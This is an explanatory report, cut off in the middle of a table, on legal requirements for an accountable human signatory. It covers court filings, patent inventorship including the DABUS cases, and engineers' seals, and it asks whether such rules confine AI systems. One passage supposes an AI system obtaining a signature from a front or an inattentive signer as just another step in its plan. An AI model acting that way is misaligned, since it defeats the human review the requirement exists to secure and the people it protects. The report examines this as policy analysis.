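# Legal requirements for an accountable human signatory, and whether they confine AI

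## What a signatory requirement is, and why it matters for AI

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a signature on every document that a party files in a civil case in United States federal court. At least one lawyer who represents the party on the record must sign, or the party personally if there is no lawyer. The court must strike an unsigned document unless someone promptly corrects the omission after learning of it, as Richmond explains in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025). This applies even if the document is correct on every point of fact and law.

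An AI system can draft such a complaint, but a person has to sign it. The US patent office (USPTO) applies the same principle to its filings. The person who submits a paper must sign it, and an AI tool cannot sign for them.

A signatory requirement is a rule that an act has no legal effect, or is unlawful, unless a named person takes responsibility for it. Such rules are common where an act can do serious damage or confers a valuable right. For example, an engineer seals the design of a bridge, a doctor is responsible for the conduct of a drug trial, a director is accountable for a company, and a bank identifies a customer before opening an account.

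### Persons, gates and fronts

"Natural person" is the legal term for a human being. "Legal person" is broader and covers anything that can own property, make contracts and defend a lawsuit, including a company. A legal person need not have a mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that maritime law came to treat ships as legal persons because a ship can do immense harm while its owner is far away and hard to hold to account. It discusses registering some AI systems for the same reason. Some signatory requirements accept a company's name, while others accept only a human's. Where a company's name is enough, it matters a good deal who controls the company.

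A signatory requirement must be met before an act can happen. A liability rule determines who pays or is punished after harm occurs, but doesn't block the act. Rule 11 contains both, because an unsigned paper cannot proceed and a person who signs carelessly can be penalized later.

The difference between a signatory requirement and a liability rule matters for AI agents, AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little supervision. A liability rule works mostly by making whoever expects to pay more careful. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding the human behind an AI agent accountable deters nothing if that person could not practicably have prevented the harm. A signatory requirement can stop the act even then, but it still depends on liability, because a signatory with nothing to lose has little reason to refuse.

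Many things AI agents do require no human signatory. A company must register any subsidiary it sets up, and the subsidiary has its own directors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent, by contrast, can create further agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which each one acts. The person legally responsible may not know that these agents exist. Some agent software pauses for a human's approval before a risky step. *Acting with AI* (2026) says these pauses respond to technical risk, and asks whether they also occur at points of legal importance, such as a large financial commitment or the publication of a factual claim. The developer chooses whether to include such an approval prompt, and the act it guards may be legally valid without it.

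A front is a person who lends a name or identity to meet a requirement without exercising the judgement that the requirement assumes. Rubber-stamping means approving something without the review that the approval should certify, and a fully qualified professional can do it with no intent to deceive. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a borderline case from Delaware. Three lawyers were involved in a brief that cited legal authorities invented by AI. The local counsel said the brief had reached him at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge found all three lawyers at fault and imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. Nothing in the case suggests that the local counsel was a front, but he had hardly any time for the review that a lawyer's name implies.

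### Three jobs of a signature

Any signature, even on a private contract, identifies a person, associates that person with the content of a document, and shows an intent to be bound by it, according to Castellani's *Introduction to the law of electronic signatures*. The model law on electronic commerce drafted by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, requires a method that identifies the person and indicates approval of the information. Neither list includes competence or careful reading. A law that makes a signature a condition of acting usually has some further purpose. The purposes of such laws fall into three categories: identification, certification and reservation.

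Identifying the signer gives the authorities someone to punish. *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers* requires the signer's name, address, e-mail address and telephone number. In *King v. Whitmer*, a suit over the 2020 election in Michigan, the losing side's lawyers argued that Rule 11 could not apply to anyone whose name was only typed. According to Richmond, the trial court dismissed the argument as frivolous. The appeals court upheld most of the sanctions but lifted them from two lawyers who had not signed the papers.

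Certification is a promise that a competent person has reviewed the work. Under Rule 11, the person who presents a paper to a court certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that it has no improper purpose, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that evidence supports the factual claims or probably will. The signer cannot pass this duty to a colleague. The Supreme Court has said that by signing, a lawyer represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment."

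The patent office has a similar requirement for a form that lists earlier inventions and publications relevant to an application, a kind of paperwork that firms like to automate. Whoever signs the form certifies that they have reviewed it and each item it lists, according to the guidance quoted in JD Supra's *Key Points from the USPTO's New Guidance on AI Use*.

Certification is also the job most likely to be left undone. Richmond complains that lawyers too often treat signing as a rote task. AI could make this worse in two ways, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises when discussing rules that put a human supervisor over AI decisions. Groups of AI agents may make so many decisions so quickly that review becomes impractical, and a supervisor who relies on a system for long enough may lose the critical distance the job needs. The supervisor can still be sued for damages, so identification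 still works, but little certification remains.

Reservation keeps work, a status or a reward for a particular group. It seems to be the oldest purpose of requiring a lawyer's signature. Richmond traces the requirement to English courts in the early sixteenth century, when it was meant to make litigants hire a lawyer and to get documents into proper form. The legal scholar Michael Risinger called it "a boon rather than a burden" to the profession. The idea that a signature vouches for good grounds came only in the 1800s. Some current rules reserve things for humans in general. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that since 1 January 2026 Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title. Patent law in many countries reserves the status of inventor for humans, as courts held when an applicant named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor.

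### When a state lifts the gate

These jobs usually come together, so it is hard to see how much each one matters until somebody removes the signature. Utah has begun to do that with prescriptions, which US state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to write. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, under a scheme that lets officials waive laws for promising technology, Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

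Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals covers 192 drugs, and physicians review the chatbot's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every renewal in this opening phase. In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move soon to renewals with no doctor involved.

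The dispute over the pilot has been largely about certification. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's head, Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients seen after six months have often changed in ways relevant to the prescription.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the chatbot with ordinary practice, where a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests "with limited individualized review" of recent tests. The office oversees the pilot, so it has some interest in portraying ordinary review as limited, and it concedes that national data on the depth of review are scarce. If the office is right, a doctor's name on a routine refill reflected less review than most patients would suppose, and Utah loses less by doing without it.

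A doctor's signature identifies who must answer for harm, and as that signature was being phased out, the state wanted Doctronic to take on the responsibility. The company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The same memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

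Reservation came up as an accusation when Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes bills to license AI medical services, attributed the resistance mainly to the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Those fears may be part of the reason, but they would not make Smith's clinical point wrong.

### The question for AI

Outcome-steering means choosing actions for their expected effect on the world and adapting when one route is blocked. A commuter whose train is cancelled still tries to reach the office by looking for a bus, calling a colleague with a car or walking. The psychologist William James distinguished this from mere motion in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that the quotation archive WIST (2012) reproduces. Iron filings drawn to a magnet follow a fixed path, so they press against a card placed in the way and stay there. Romeo climbs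 a wall that separates him from Juliet because, for the lover, "it is the end which is fixed."

An AI system that steers toward outcomes resembles the commuter in this respect. Suppose its plan involves forming a company, building something or running a drug trial, and the law requires a human signatory. Does the requirement limit the plan, or does finding a signatory become another step in it?

One reason a signatory requirement may matter for AI is that it confines the system, which means limiting what it can bring about rather than recording who answers for it. The signatory is a human who can read the plan, ask questions and refuse, and who could lose a licence, savings or liberty by signing carelessly. An AI system cannot supply the signatory's consent itself, however capable it is.

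The other answer is that the signatory can be a front, because an AI system can obtain a signature like any other input. Some people will sign for money without checking what they sign, and others will sign because they are busy or trust the software. If one person refuses, the system can ask someone else. The requirement then creates a market for signatures and a record of whom to blame.

The two answers could each be right about different requirements. A signatory requirement may also change a plan without stopping it. If the easiest way to get a signature is to draw up a design that a careful engineer would approve anyway, the requirement has served its purpose. Much depends on whether it is harder to satisfy an honest signatory than to find a dishonest or inattentive one, and on whether the plan can go ahead without a signature. A legislature or an agency can lawfully allow that, as Utah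 did with its waiver. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI in healthcare too.

### Four questions for every case

The details of each requirement decide most of this, so the same four questions apply to every case:

1. Who must sign? The rule may demand a human, accept a company, or insist on a licence that few people hold.
2. What must the signatory know or do? Some rules want only a name, and others want personal supervision of the work.
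3. Who checks, and do they check the name, the person's identity or the review itself?
4. What does a false signature cost the person who gives it?

The less a person stands to lose by signing improperly, and the less likely they are to be caught, the more readily they can sign.

The rules for court filings are clear about who must sign and what the signatory must do, but weaker on checking. Rule 11 does not require anyone to inspect the signer's inquiry before filing, so an opponent or a judge has to test it afterwards. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, Hicks writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Most of those decisions involve people representing themselves, who have no professional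 licence at stake, so the total is a poor measure of how lawyers behave.

The number of recorded cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings is now falling. Damien Charlotin, the researcher who tracks them, logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, which suggests that better drafting has reduced the count more than any added care by the lawyers who sign. The count includes only fabrications that reached a court, so it doesn't show how many the signing lawyers caught before filing.

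A judge who finds a breach of Rule 11 may fine the signer, order payment of the other side's legal fees or dismiss the case. Sanctions are discretionary, so the judge may also impose none, and any sanction must be no more severe than is needed to deter a repetition. A lawyer who receives an opponent's motion for sanctions can avoid that motion by withdrawing or correcting the disputed paper within 21 days.

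## Patents: the rulings on DABUS

A court filing carries the signature of the person who presents it, but a patent application must also name the inventor, who may have had no part in the filing. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, and in most countries that right belongs first to whoever made the invention. An employer or investor who applies must therefore say who the inventor was and how they acquired the right. Since 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, has sought patents for inventions he attributes to a machine.

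### Thaler's applications

On 17 October 2018 Thaler applied for British and European patents on a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile. Three weeks later he applied for patents on a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency. He stated on the British forms that he was not the inventor, and he named no inventor on the European ones. When the patent offices asked for the inventor's name, he gave DABUS, an AI system he had built and owned. The High Court of England and Wales recounts the British applications in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), and the appeal boards of the European Patent Office (EPO) recount the European ones in *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021).

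Thaler maintained that DABUS had received only general training in the field, had no particular problem to solve, and had both conceived the inventions and identified them as new. He told the EPO, "Machines should not own patents," and claimed the rights himself as the machine's owner.

No office or court in Britain tested Thaler's claim that DABUS made the inventions. Lord Kitchin, who gave the UK Supreme Court's judgment in 2023, stressed that the patent office could not question Thaler's statements of fact and that the courts had assumed they were true. The British rulings therefore decide what happens when an applicant says a machine made an invention, but they are not evidence that DABUS made one.

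### Why the offices and courts refused

Thaler's patent applications named DABUS as the inventor, which raised two problems. The statutes use "inventor" for persons, and DABUS was not a person. DABUS also could not own an invention, so it had nothing to transfer to Thaler.

The EPO raised both objections. The European Patent Convention requires an application to designate the inventor and, if the applicant is someone else, to state how the applicant acquired the right to the patent. Thaler first wrote that he had acquired it as DABUS's employer, then that he was its successor in title. The EPO replied that a machine can neither be an employee nor transfer a right. On appeal, he also offered an alternative version that identified no inventor and based his right on owning and creating DABUS. In December 2021, the Legal Board of Appeal rejected both versions, holding that an inventor must have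 legal capacity.

In the United States, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled against Thaler in August 2022. It relied on the plain text of the Patent Act, as Foley & Lardner (2022) explain. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023.

The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023, after he had lost at every lower level. British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the court held that the inventor must be a person. It also held that owning a machine does not entitle anyone to the inventions it produces.

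Australia came closest to accepting DABUS as an inventor after a contested hearing. A single judge of the Federal Court ruled for Thaler in July 2021, but the Full Federal Court reversed that decision in April 2022. New Zealand's High Court ruled against him in March 2023. In *DABUS* (2024), Germany's highest civil court surveyed these judgments, found that courts had almost uniformly held that only a natural person can be an inventor, and agreed with them. The Seoul High Court and the Tokyo District Court also ruled against Thaler in May 2024, and Japan's Intellectual Property High Court upheld the Tokyo ruling in January 2025.

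Canada's Patent Appeal Board refused Thaler's application in June 2025 because he had named no proper inventor and held no assignment from one, the same two reasons the EPO gave, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be An Inventor*. Thaler appealed to the Federal Court of Canada that December, asking it to declare DABUS a valid inventor (Elmallah, Reingold and Burns, 2025, *Appeal Filed*). Lenczner Slaght (2025) points out that a win would still leave open how much human input turns an AI system's output into a human invention.

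South Africa did grant Thaler a patent in 2021 with DABUS named as the inventor. Under its registration system, the patent office grants a patent if the papers are in order and leaves arguments about validity to the courts. Nobody there examined whether a machine could be an inventor, so the grant carries little weight as a precedent.

Thaler also lost a copyright case in the United States, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which courts held that a work needs a human author. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

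### Ryan Abbott's case for AI inventors

Ryan Abbott, a law professor who organised the DABUS test cases and argued for Thaler in London in 2025, wants the law to recognise AI systems as inventors and give the patents to the systems' owners. Thaler's side argued to the EPO that the tests for a patentable invention are whether it is new, whether it would have been obvious to a specialist, and whether industry can use it, and that none of these depends on who or what came up with it. They added that if an application fails because there is no human to name, nobody can own what an inventive machine produces, and investors have less reason to build one.

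The second part of the argument concerns honesty. Abbott's side argued that the public has an interest in knowing how an invention came about, and that naming the machine credits the people who built it. They predicted that requiring a human name would push applicants to "mask the identity of the actual inventor" by naming a person instead, creating what this report calls fronts.

The EPO's board agreed that the convention does not confine patents to human-made inventions. But it saw the naming of an inventor as part of a system for deciding who holds the right to the patent and for honouring the inventor's right to be mentioned, and a machine can hold neither right. The board did not think this left owners of AI systems without options, because it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor, and he was free to describe the machine's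 part elsewhere in the application. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the test cases, lost but announced the ruling as a decision that "Offers Path Forward".

The German court gave a similar answer in 2024. It reasoned that an applicant could always name a human inventor, because no system then known to science searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.

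This deals fairly well with the worry about investment, since the owner can get the patent by another route. It does much less for honesty, because if owning or starting the machine is enough to be named on the patent, the public can learn very little from that name about how the invention came about.

### Naming the human instead

Thaler then tried the other route and named himself. Whether an office accepted him depended heavily on what else he wrote.

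In Germany, Thaler submitted a main request and several fallbacks. One fallback named him as the inventor and added a sentence to the description stating that DABUS had created the invention. The court refused it because the added sentence cast doubt on the name in the form. Another named "Stephen L. Thaler, PhD", with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court accepted that version. The judges thought the note made it clear enough that DABUS was a means Thaler had used, and they considered the note legally irrelevant.

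The German standard for the human's contribution is low. A contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if it was not inventive in itself. The judges declined to decide whether making or owning the system is enough, or whether the person must have programmed it for the task, started the search or chosen among its results.

Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court went further into the facts in June 2025. It refused to list DABUS as the inventor but ordered the patent office to resume examining the application with Thaler as the inventor. The court explained in *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025) that a person qualifies by contributing substantially to the AI system's processing of data, recognising the result as a patentable invention and applying for protection. Thaler had helped supply data and train DABUS, and had recognised the invention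 in its output. This is hard to reconcile with his statements to the British and European patent offices that DABUS had no special training for these inventions and that the machine identified their novelty.

The same change of approach failed in England. On 22 December 2023, two days after losing in the Supreme Court, Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor in a follow-up application. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". He explained that only his understanding of the law had changed, not his belief about the facts.

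Michael Tappin KC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, rejected the form in September 2025 as "obviously defective". He said the Supreme Court had confirmed that machines cannot be inventors but had not changed what makes a human an inventor. Thaler argued that a person might qualify by training or owning the system, causing it to produce the invention, or being the first person to appreciate its output. The judge left that question open because Thaler's own papers identified only DABUS as the deviser, which was enough to reject the form.

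On 5 February 2026, an EPO technical board ruled on a similar attempt in *T 0528/25*. It held that people can, in principle, be the inventors of things developed with AI. The board reasoned that the convention does not exclude such inventions from protection but does require a named person, so protection would be impossible if no human counted. It concluded that, since any AI system needs some human input, one can look for a person who made a "causal contribution".

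Thaler still lost, because his main request named him on the form while the attached statement attributed the invention to DABUS. The examiners had already rejected a milder version, in which he had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, because they read "conceive" as meaning that DABUS was the inventor. Less than four weeks before the hearing, his lawyers offered a bare form with only his name on it, but the board would not admit it at that stage. Thaler had already filed a further application split off from this one, as Just Patent Law (2026) noted, so he may get to try again.

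### "Well, was it really him?"

At the UK Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked Stuart Baran, counsel for the patent office, what would have happened if Thaler had simply named himself as the inventor on the form. Baran replied that the office would not have objected. He said it does not ask "well, was it really him?", even when the only possible inventors are human. It doesn't ask whether the real inventor was a colleague or check that the named person exists, and it has no power to do so.

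In the 2025 case Thaler complained that he was being treated worse for being open about the AI. Tappin agreed that an applicant who named himself and did not mention the AI would have met no objection. He suggested that a rule requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but said that was not a matter for him.

Under European rules, the EPO does not verify whether the designation of the inventor is accurate. German applicants have a legal duty to tell the truth, but the German patent office is likewise not responsible, in principle, for checking what they declare.

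All three offices therefore check that the form names a human and that the applicant has not contradicted it. A person who lent their name as inventor, as some trademark lawyers have lent their signatures, would pass. Thaler failed because he was trying to establish a principle and kept putting the machine's role on the record. His defeats are weak evidence of how a company that wanted only the patent would fare.

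The European position can be read more charitably. If a modest contribution makes someone an inventor in law, a researcher who sets up an AI system and recognises a good result is a real inventor, not a front. The requirement is then so easy for the signatory to meet that there is less reason to fake it.

### The American test of conception

The United States checks just as lightly but uses a much stricter definition. In February 2024 the US patent office told examiners and applicants to assess AI-assisted inventions with the *Pannu* factors, the courts' test for joint inventorship, named after a 1998 case. Each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, the contribution must matter relative to the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what specialists already know. The office had signalled that it might reject claims where the human's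 contribution was too small, according to Chambers' *Life Sciences and Pharma IP 2026* (2026).

The office withdrew all of this in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025). It reasoned that the *Pannu* factors divide credit among people and an AI system is not a person, so joint inventorship does not arise when a single person works with AI. AI systems now count as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database, even when they "generate ideas". The office presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors. It tells examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor, and it will not let an applicant claim the earlier filing date of a foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI tool.

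The legal definition of an inventor did not change. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which the courts take to mean forming in one's own mind a definite, lasting idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough for someone with ordinary skill to carry it out without extensive research or experiment. An inventor who cannot describe the invention in detail will have trouble proving that they conceived it.

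*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) reviews drug cases that show who counts as an inventor. Company scientists had the idea of using the compound AZT against HIV before they knew whether it would work in patients. They were the inventors of that use, but the government researchers who later confirmed that AZT acted against the virus were not. In an older case, the patent office's appeal board held that merely proposing a problem does not necessarily make someone an inventor. But in a dispute where nobody had conceived the active compound beforehand, the board credited the researcher who identified it among several candidates.

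The antibiotic DN1 shows how AI makes this awkward. In work that Aarti Krishnan and colleagues published in 2025, a generative system proposed nearly 30 million molecular structures. Filtering left 22 compounds to synthesise and test, and DN1 proved potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection. The researchers had defined the problem and the criteria, but they did not know DN1's structure until the system produced it. Goldstein and Holman think the researchers might not be inventors under existing case law, though the two lawyers say they lack the full facts and cannot give an opinion on the actual case.

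The dispute over DN1, a compound picked from several candidates, suggests the opposite. If people chose DN1 and understood why it was promising, their choice might count as conception. That would be harder to argue if software chose it. Goldstein and Holman could not tell from the published account whether people were involved in the final selection.

Goldstein and Holman complain that the guidance does not cover what happens if the person named on an application never conceived the invention. Under the statute that person is not an inventor, but an examiner who presumes that the named inventors are correct has little reason to check.

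Different countries can therefore recognise different inventors on the same facts. Switzerland accepted Thaler as the inventor because he trained the system and recognised its result. If DABUS worked as he says, he would probably fail the American test.

### Challenges after the grant

Someone with both a reason and a right to complain can still challenge a wrongly named inventor after the patent office has accepted the name. In Germany, the court explained, people who believe they are the true inventors can demand the patent for themselves and have the record corrected. This works when one engineer has taken credit for another's idea, but it is little use when the uncredited contributor is a machine, because a machine has no right to assert and cannot sue.

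American law gives that role to competitors as well. A company accused of infringing a patent can argue that the patent is invalid because it names the wrong inventors. The owner can usually save the patent by correcting the names under section 256 of the Patent Act, but a case about deck railings showed in April 2026 that this is not always possible.

Fortress Iron, a maker of fences and railings, developed a cable railing with help from Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm who suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables. Fortress named only its own people on two patents. It later sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, and conceded during the lawsuit that Lin and Huang were co-inventors. Fortress found Lin and added him to one of the patents through the correction procedure, but it could not find Huang, who had left his job years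 earlier without a forwarding address. A court can order a correction only after notifying everyone concerned, and the Federal Circuit ruled that this included Huang. It therefore held both patents invalid, as IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) recounts.

No AI was involved in the railings, but Goldstein and Holman see a risk for AI-assisted inventions. Fortress could have saved its patents by finding Huang, whereas nobody can ever add an AI system to a patent as an inventor. If an AI system contributed so much that the human's conception was incomplete, nobody could correct the error.

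The comparison with Huang is imperfect because the Patent Act defines inventors as individuals, so a patent that leaves out a machine does not omit anyone the Act requires it to name. The more direct danger to the patent is that no human conceived the complete invention. Goldstein and Holman's argument depends only on that second point, and it would hold even if the courts agree with the patent office that AI is a tool.

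In late 2026, lawyers were still treating challenges to patents on the ground that no human made the invention as something to prepare for. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, said this defence was likely to become common. It noted that the patent office's guidance does not bind judges, who had yet to rule on its approach. Sterne Kessler's *When AI drives discovery* (2026) uses a hypothetical example in which a maker of generic drugs attacks a company's valuable patent because no human invented the compound, yet the company named its chief executive and co-founders as inventors.

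Because courts presume that a granted patent is valid, such a challenger must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. IPWatchdog points out that records too thin to show who conceived the invention may also be too thin to prove that the named inventor didn't. But each side in litigation can demand the other's documents, and using an AI system can leave detailed records. For example, a prompt that asks for "a mechanism that resists rotation during installation" shows that an engineer had a goal but not that they had a solution.

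The law firm Nixon Peabody recommends that every claim (a numbered statement of what a patent protects) have at least one human inventor with a documented contribution. It warns that a single claim without one might invalidate the whole patent. In its example of a safe prompt, a person gives the AI system genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions. The firm considers a request to find possible treatments in all available cancer data too general, so a human would then have to do further creative selection or testing. IPWatchdog adds that inventors should record the options they rejected and why, since choosing well among an AI system's proposals is some of the best evidence that a person understood the invention.

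Advice like this might lead a company to put a scientist in real control of the search, which is the purpose of the conception test, or it might teach the company to produce paperwork that makes a nominal inventor look like a real one. The outcome probably depends on how closely courts examine the records, which they have not yet had to do.

The penalties for a false name fall mainly on the patent's owner. If a court finds that the applicant deliberately deceived the patent office about something that decided the grant, it can refuse to enforce the patent at all. Intent is hard to prove, and an incomplete record alone is not enough. The person named also takes some risk. Thaler's lawyers told the EPO that he had disclosed DABUS's role partly because misrepresenting oneself as an inventor is a crime in many jurisdictions, citing US law as an example.

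How much of this checking happens depends on the money at stake. A competitor will spend heavily to defeat a patent on a profitable drug. But there is little reason to investigate a patent that no one wants to infringe, so a falsely named inventor on a minor patent may never be discovered.

### What an applicant loses without an inventor

The lack of a human inventor blocks only the patent. Anyone may still make and sell Thaler's container unless another law or patent forbids it. The requirement to name a human inventor therefore doesn't constrain an AI system that aims only to get a product made, or a company willing to keep its method secret, but it matters when a plan depends on using a patent to exclude competitors.

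The lack of a patent often matters in medicine, because bringing a drug to market can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and investors usually expect a period without competition in return. Goldstein and Holman warn that doubtful patents would discourage that investment and push companies toward secrecy, although drug regulators require too much disclosure for secrecy to work everywhere. The lack of a human inventor could therefore stop a drug's development by cutting off its funding. The company can avoid this if it can name one person whose claim to have conceived the molecule survives a challenge.

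Goldstein and Holman would rather remove the requirement. They practise at Sterne Kessler, a firm that advises on patents, but write in their own names. They propose that Congress replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor, abolish the inventor's oath, and let the legal or equitable owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. A company could then patent a molecule its AI system designed without any human having to swear to inventing it.

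## Engineering: the licensed engineer's stamp

A badly designed building can kill the people inside it, so American states restrict engineering to licensed people, with some large exceptions, and require them to put a personal seal, or stamp, on their designs. Each state has its own licensing board. The boards' national association, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), publishes a template for state legislation.

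NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) makes it unlawful to practise engineering, or offer to, without a licence or an exemption. Only an individual who has qualified by education, experience and examination can be a professional engineer, and the licence is not transferable. A firm can sell engineering services if it designates a licensed engineer as its managing agent. A company's name on a drawing is therefore not enough, and an AI system cannot hold a licence.

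States differ on which documents need a seal. Alabama requires one on all drawings, specifications, reports and other engineering documents that the licensee prepared or supervised, according to a survey of state rules by the law firm Baker Donelson. *Section 327.411* of the Missouri Revised Statutes does not require a seal on preliminary or incomplete documents. The duty to have a licensed professional in charge is wider than the duty to seal. It covers all practice of the profession, at every stage of a project, according to CSI (2024), an association for people who write building specifications. The seal matters most when someone applies for a building permit, because a city office will normally reject plans that lack a required seal.

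In Britain, by contrast, anyone may call themselves an engineer and design most kinds of structure. Only people registered with the Engineering Council may use the title Chartered Engineer, but the title is evidence of competence and is seldom required to do the work. For most buildings, the main legal safeguard is an inspector who checks the design and construction against national regulations, whoever drew the plans. American cities review plans too, in addition to the licensing requirement. The two professions regard each other as comparable. NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reported that a mutual recognition agreement with the United Kingdom was in operation.

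### Responsible charge and plan stamping

An American engineer may seal only work over which they had responsible charge, which the *Model Law* defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of the engineering. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to have authority to change or reject the work, both in progress and at the end, and to use that authority by continuously examining and directing the work. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design. North Carolina engineers must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, according to ethics training slides from the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026).

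None of this requires the engineer to draw the plans. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) even dropped the word "employee" from its rule on supervision, while keeping the ban on sealing work that the engineer did not control and supervise. But the engineer has to be involved while the work is going on. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, states in *Responsible Charge* (2017) that the engineer should take an active part from conception to completion. By its definition, someone who reviews finished drawings without having been involved in developing them is not in responsible charge.

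Plan stamping means sealing work that one did not supervise. A board can object to it even if the design is sound, because the seal certifies both the design and how it was produced. A finished drawing doesn't show which loads the designer forgot to calculate, but an engineer who supervised the work had many chances to ask about them.

The boundary is not always obvious. *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent v. Missouri Board of Architects* began with an architect who wanted another $17,000 from a client, Landmark, and refused to seal his plans until he got it. Landmark hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, instead. Bird reviewed the plans, made the changes needed for the planning commission's approval, and sealed every page. Nobody said the final plans were substandard, yet in May 2003 the board sought to discipline him. Judge Wolff framed the issue as whether a board can punish an engineer for sealing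 plans drafted largely by a licensed architect whom the engineer had not personally supervised. Bird was hardly a front, since he did real work on the plans, but the case shows that a client who cannot get a seal from one professional can try another.

The frequency of plan stamping is hard to establish. PDHonline, which sells courses to engineers, lists it among the most common violations in state boards' newsletters but gives no counts. More recently, the licensure committee reported in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) that many state boards have seen more cases of alleged sealing fraud. The committee gave no figures either, so the trend rests on the boards' impressions.

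Much of what the committee described is forgery rather than engineers lending their names. Online brokers offer customers "sealed" engineering work, and some of the seals are copied from real engineers or made up. The *Model Law* defines a seal as just "a symbol, image, or list of information", and software can reproduce any of those. The committee proposed clearer definitions of seals and digital signatures but conceded that these would not stop the fraud. Its chair, Lance Kinney, raised the idea of replacing the seal with the kind of authentication that banks use, such as two-factor login or cryptographic keys. That would make it much harder to steal an engineer's identity, but it would not show whether the real engineer had supervised the work.

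### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186, according to Judge Smith's opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). The mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, to find the cause, and it published its findings in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

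The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, both hung from the same six steel rods, which ran from the roof through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one. Each walkway's beams rested on their own nuts and washers, so the nuts at the fourth floor carried only the fourth-floor walkway.

The steel fabricator, Havens, found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of rods, one running from the roof to the upper walkway and the other from the upper walkway to the lower one. The lower walkway then hung from the upper walkway's beams instead of from the roof rods.

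The change was as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the upper one's ankles. The rope would carry the same total weight as before, but the upper person's hands would support two bodies instead of one. If each walkway at the Hyatt put a load *P* on each of its connections, the change raised the load on a fourth-floor connection from *P* to 2*P*.

The bureau calculated the loads that the designers should have allowed for and tested replicas of the connection until they failed. Under the safety factor implied by the city's building code, the connection should have been able to carry at least 1.67 times the design load.

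| Each fourth-floor connection, in thousands of pounds | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength expected under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Average strength, estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Strength as a share of what the code implied | 60% | 27% |

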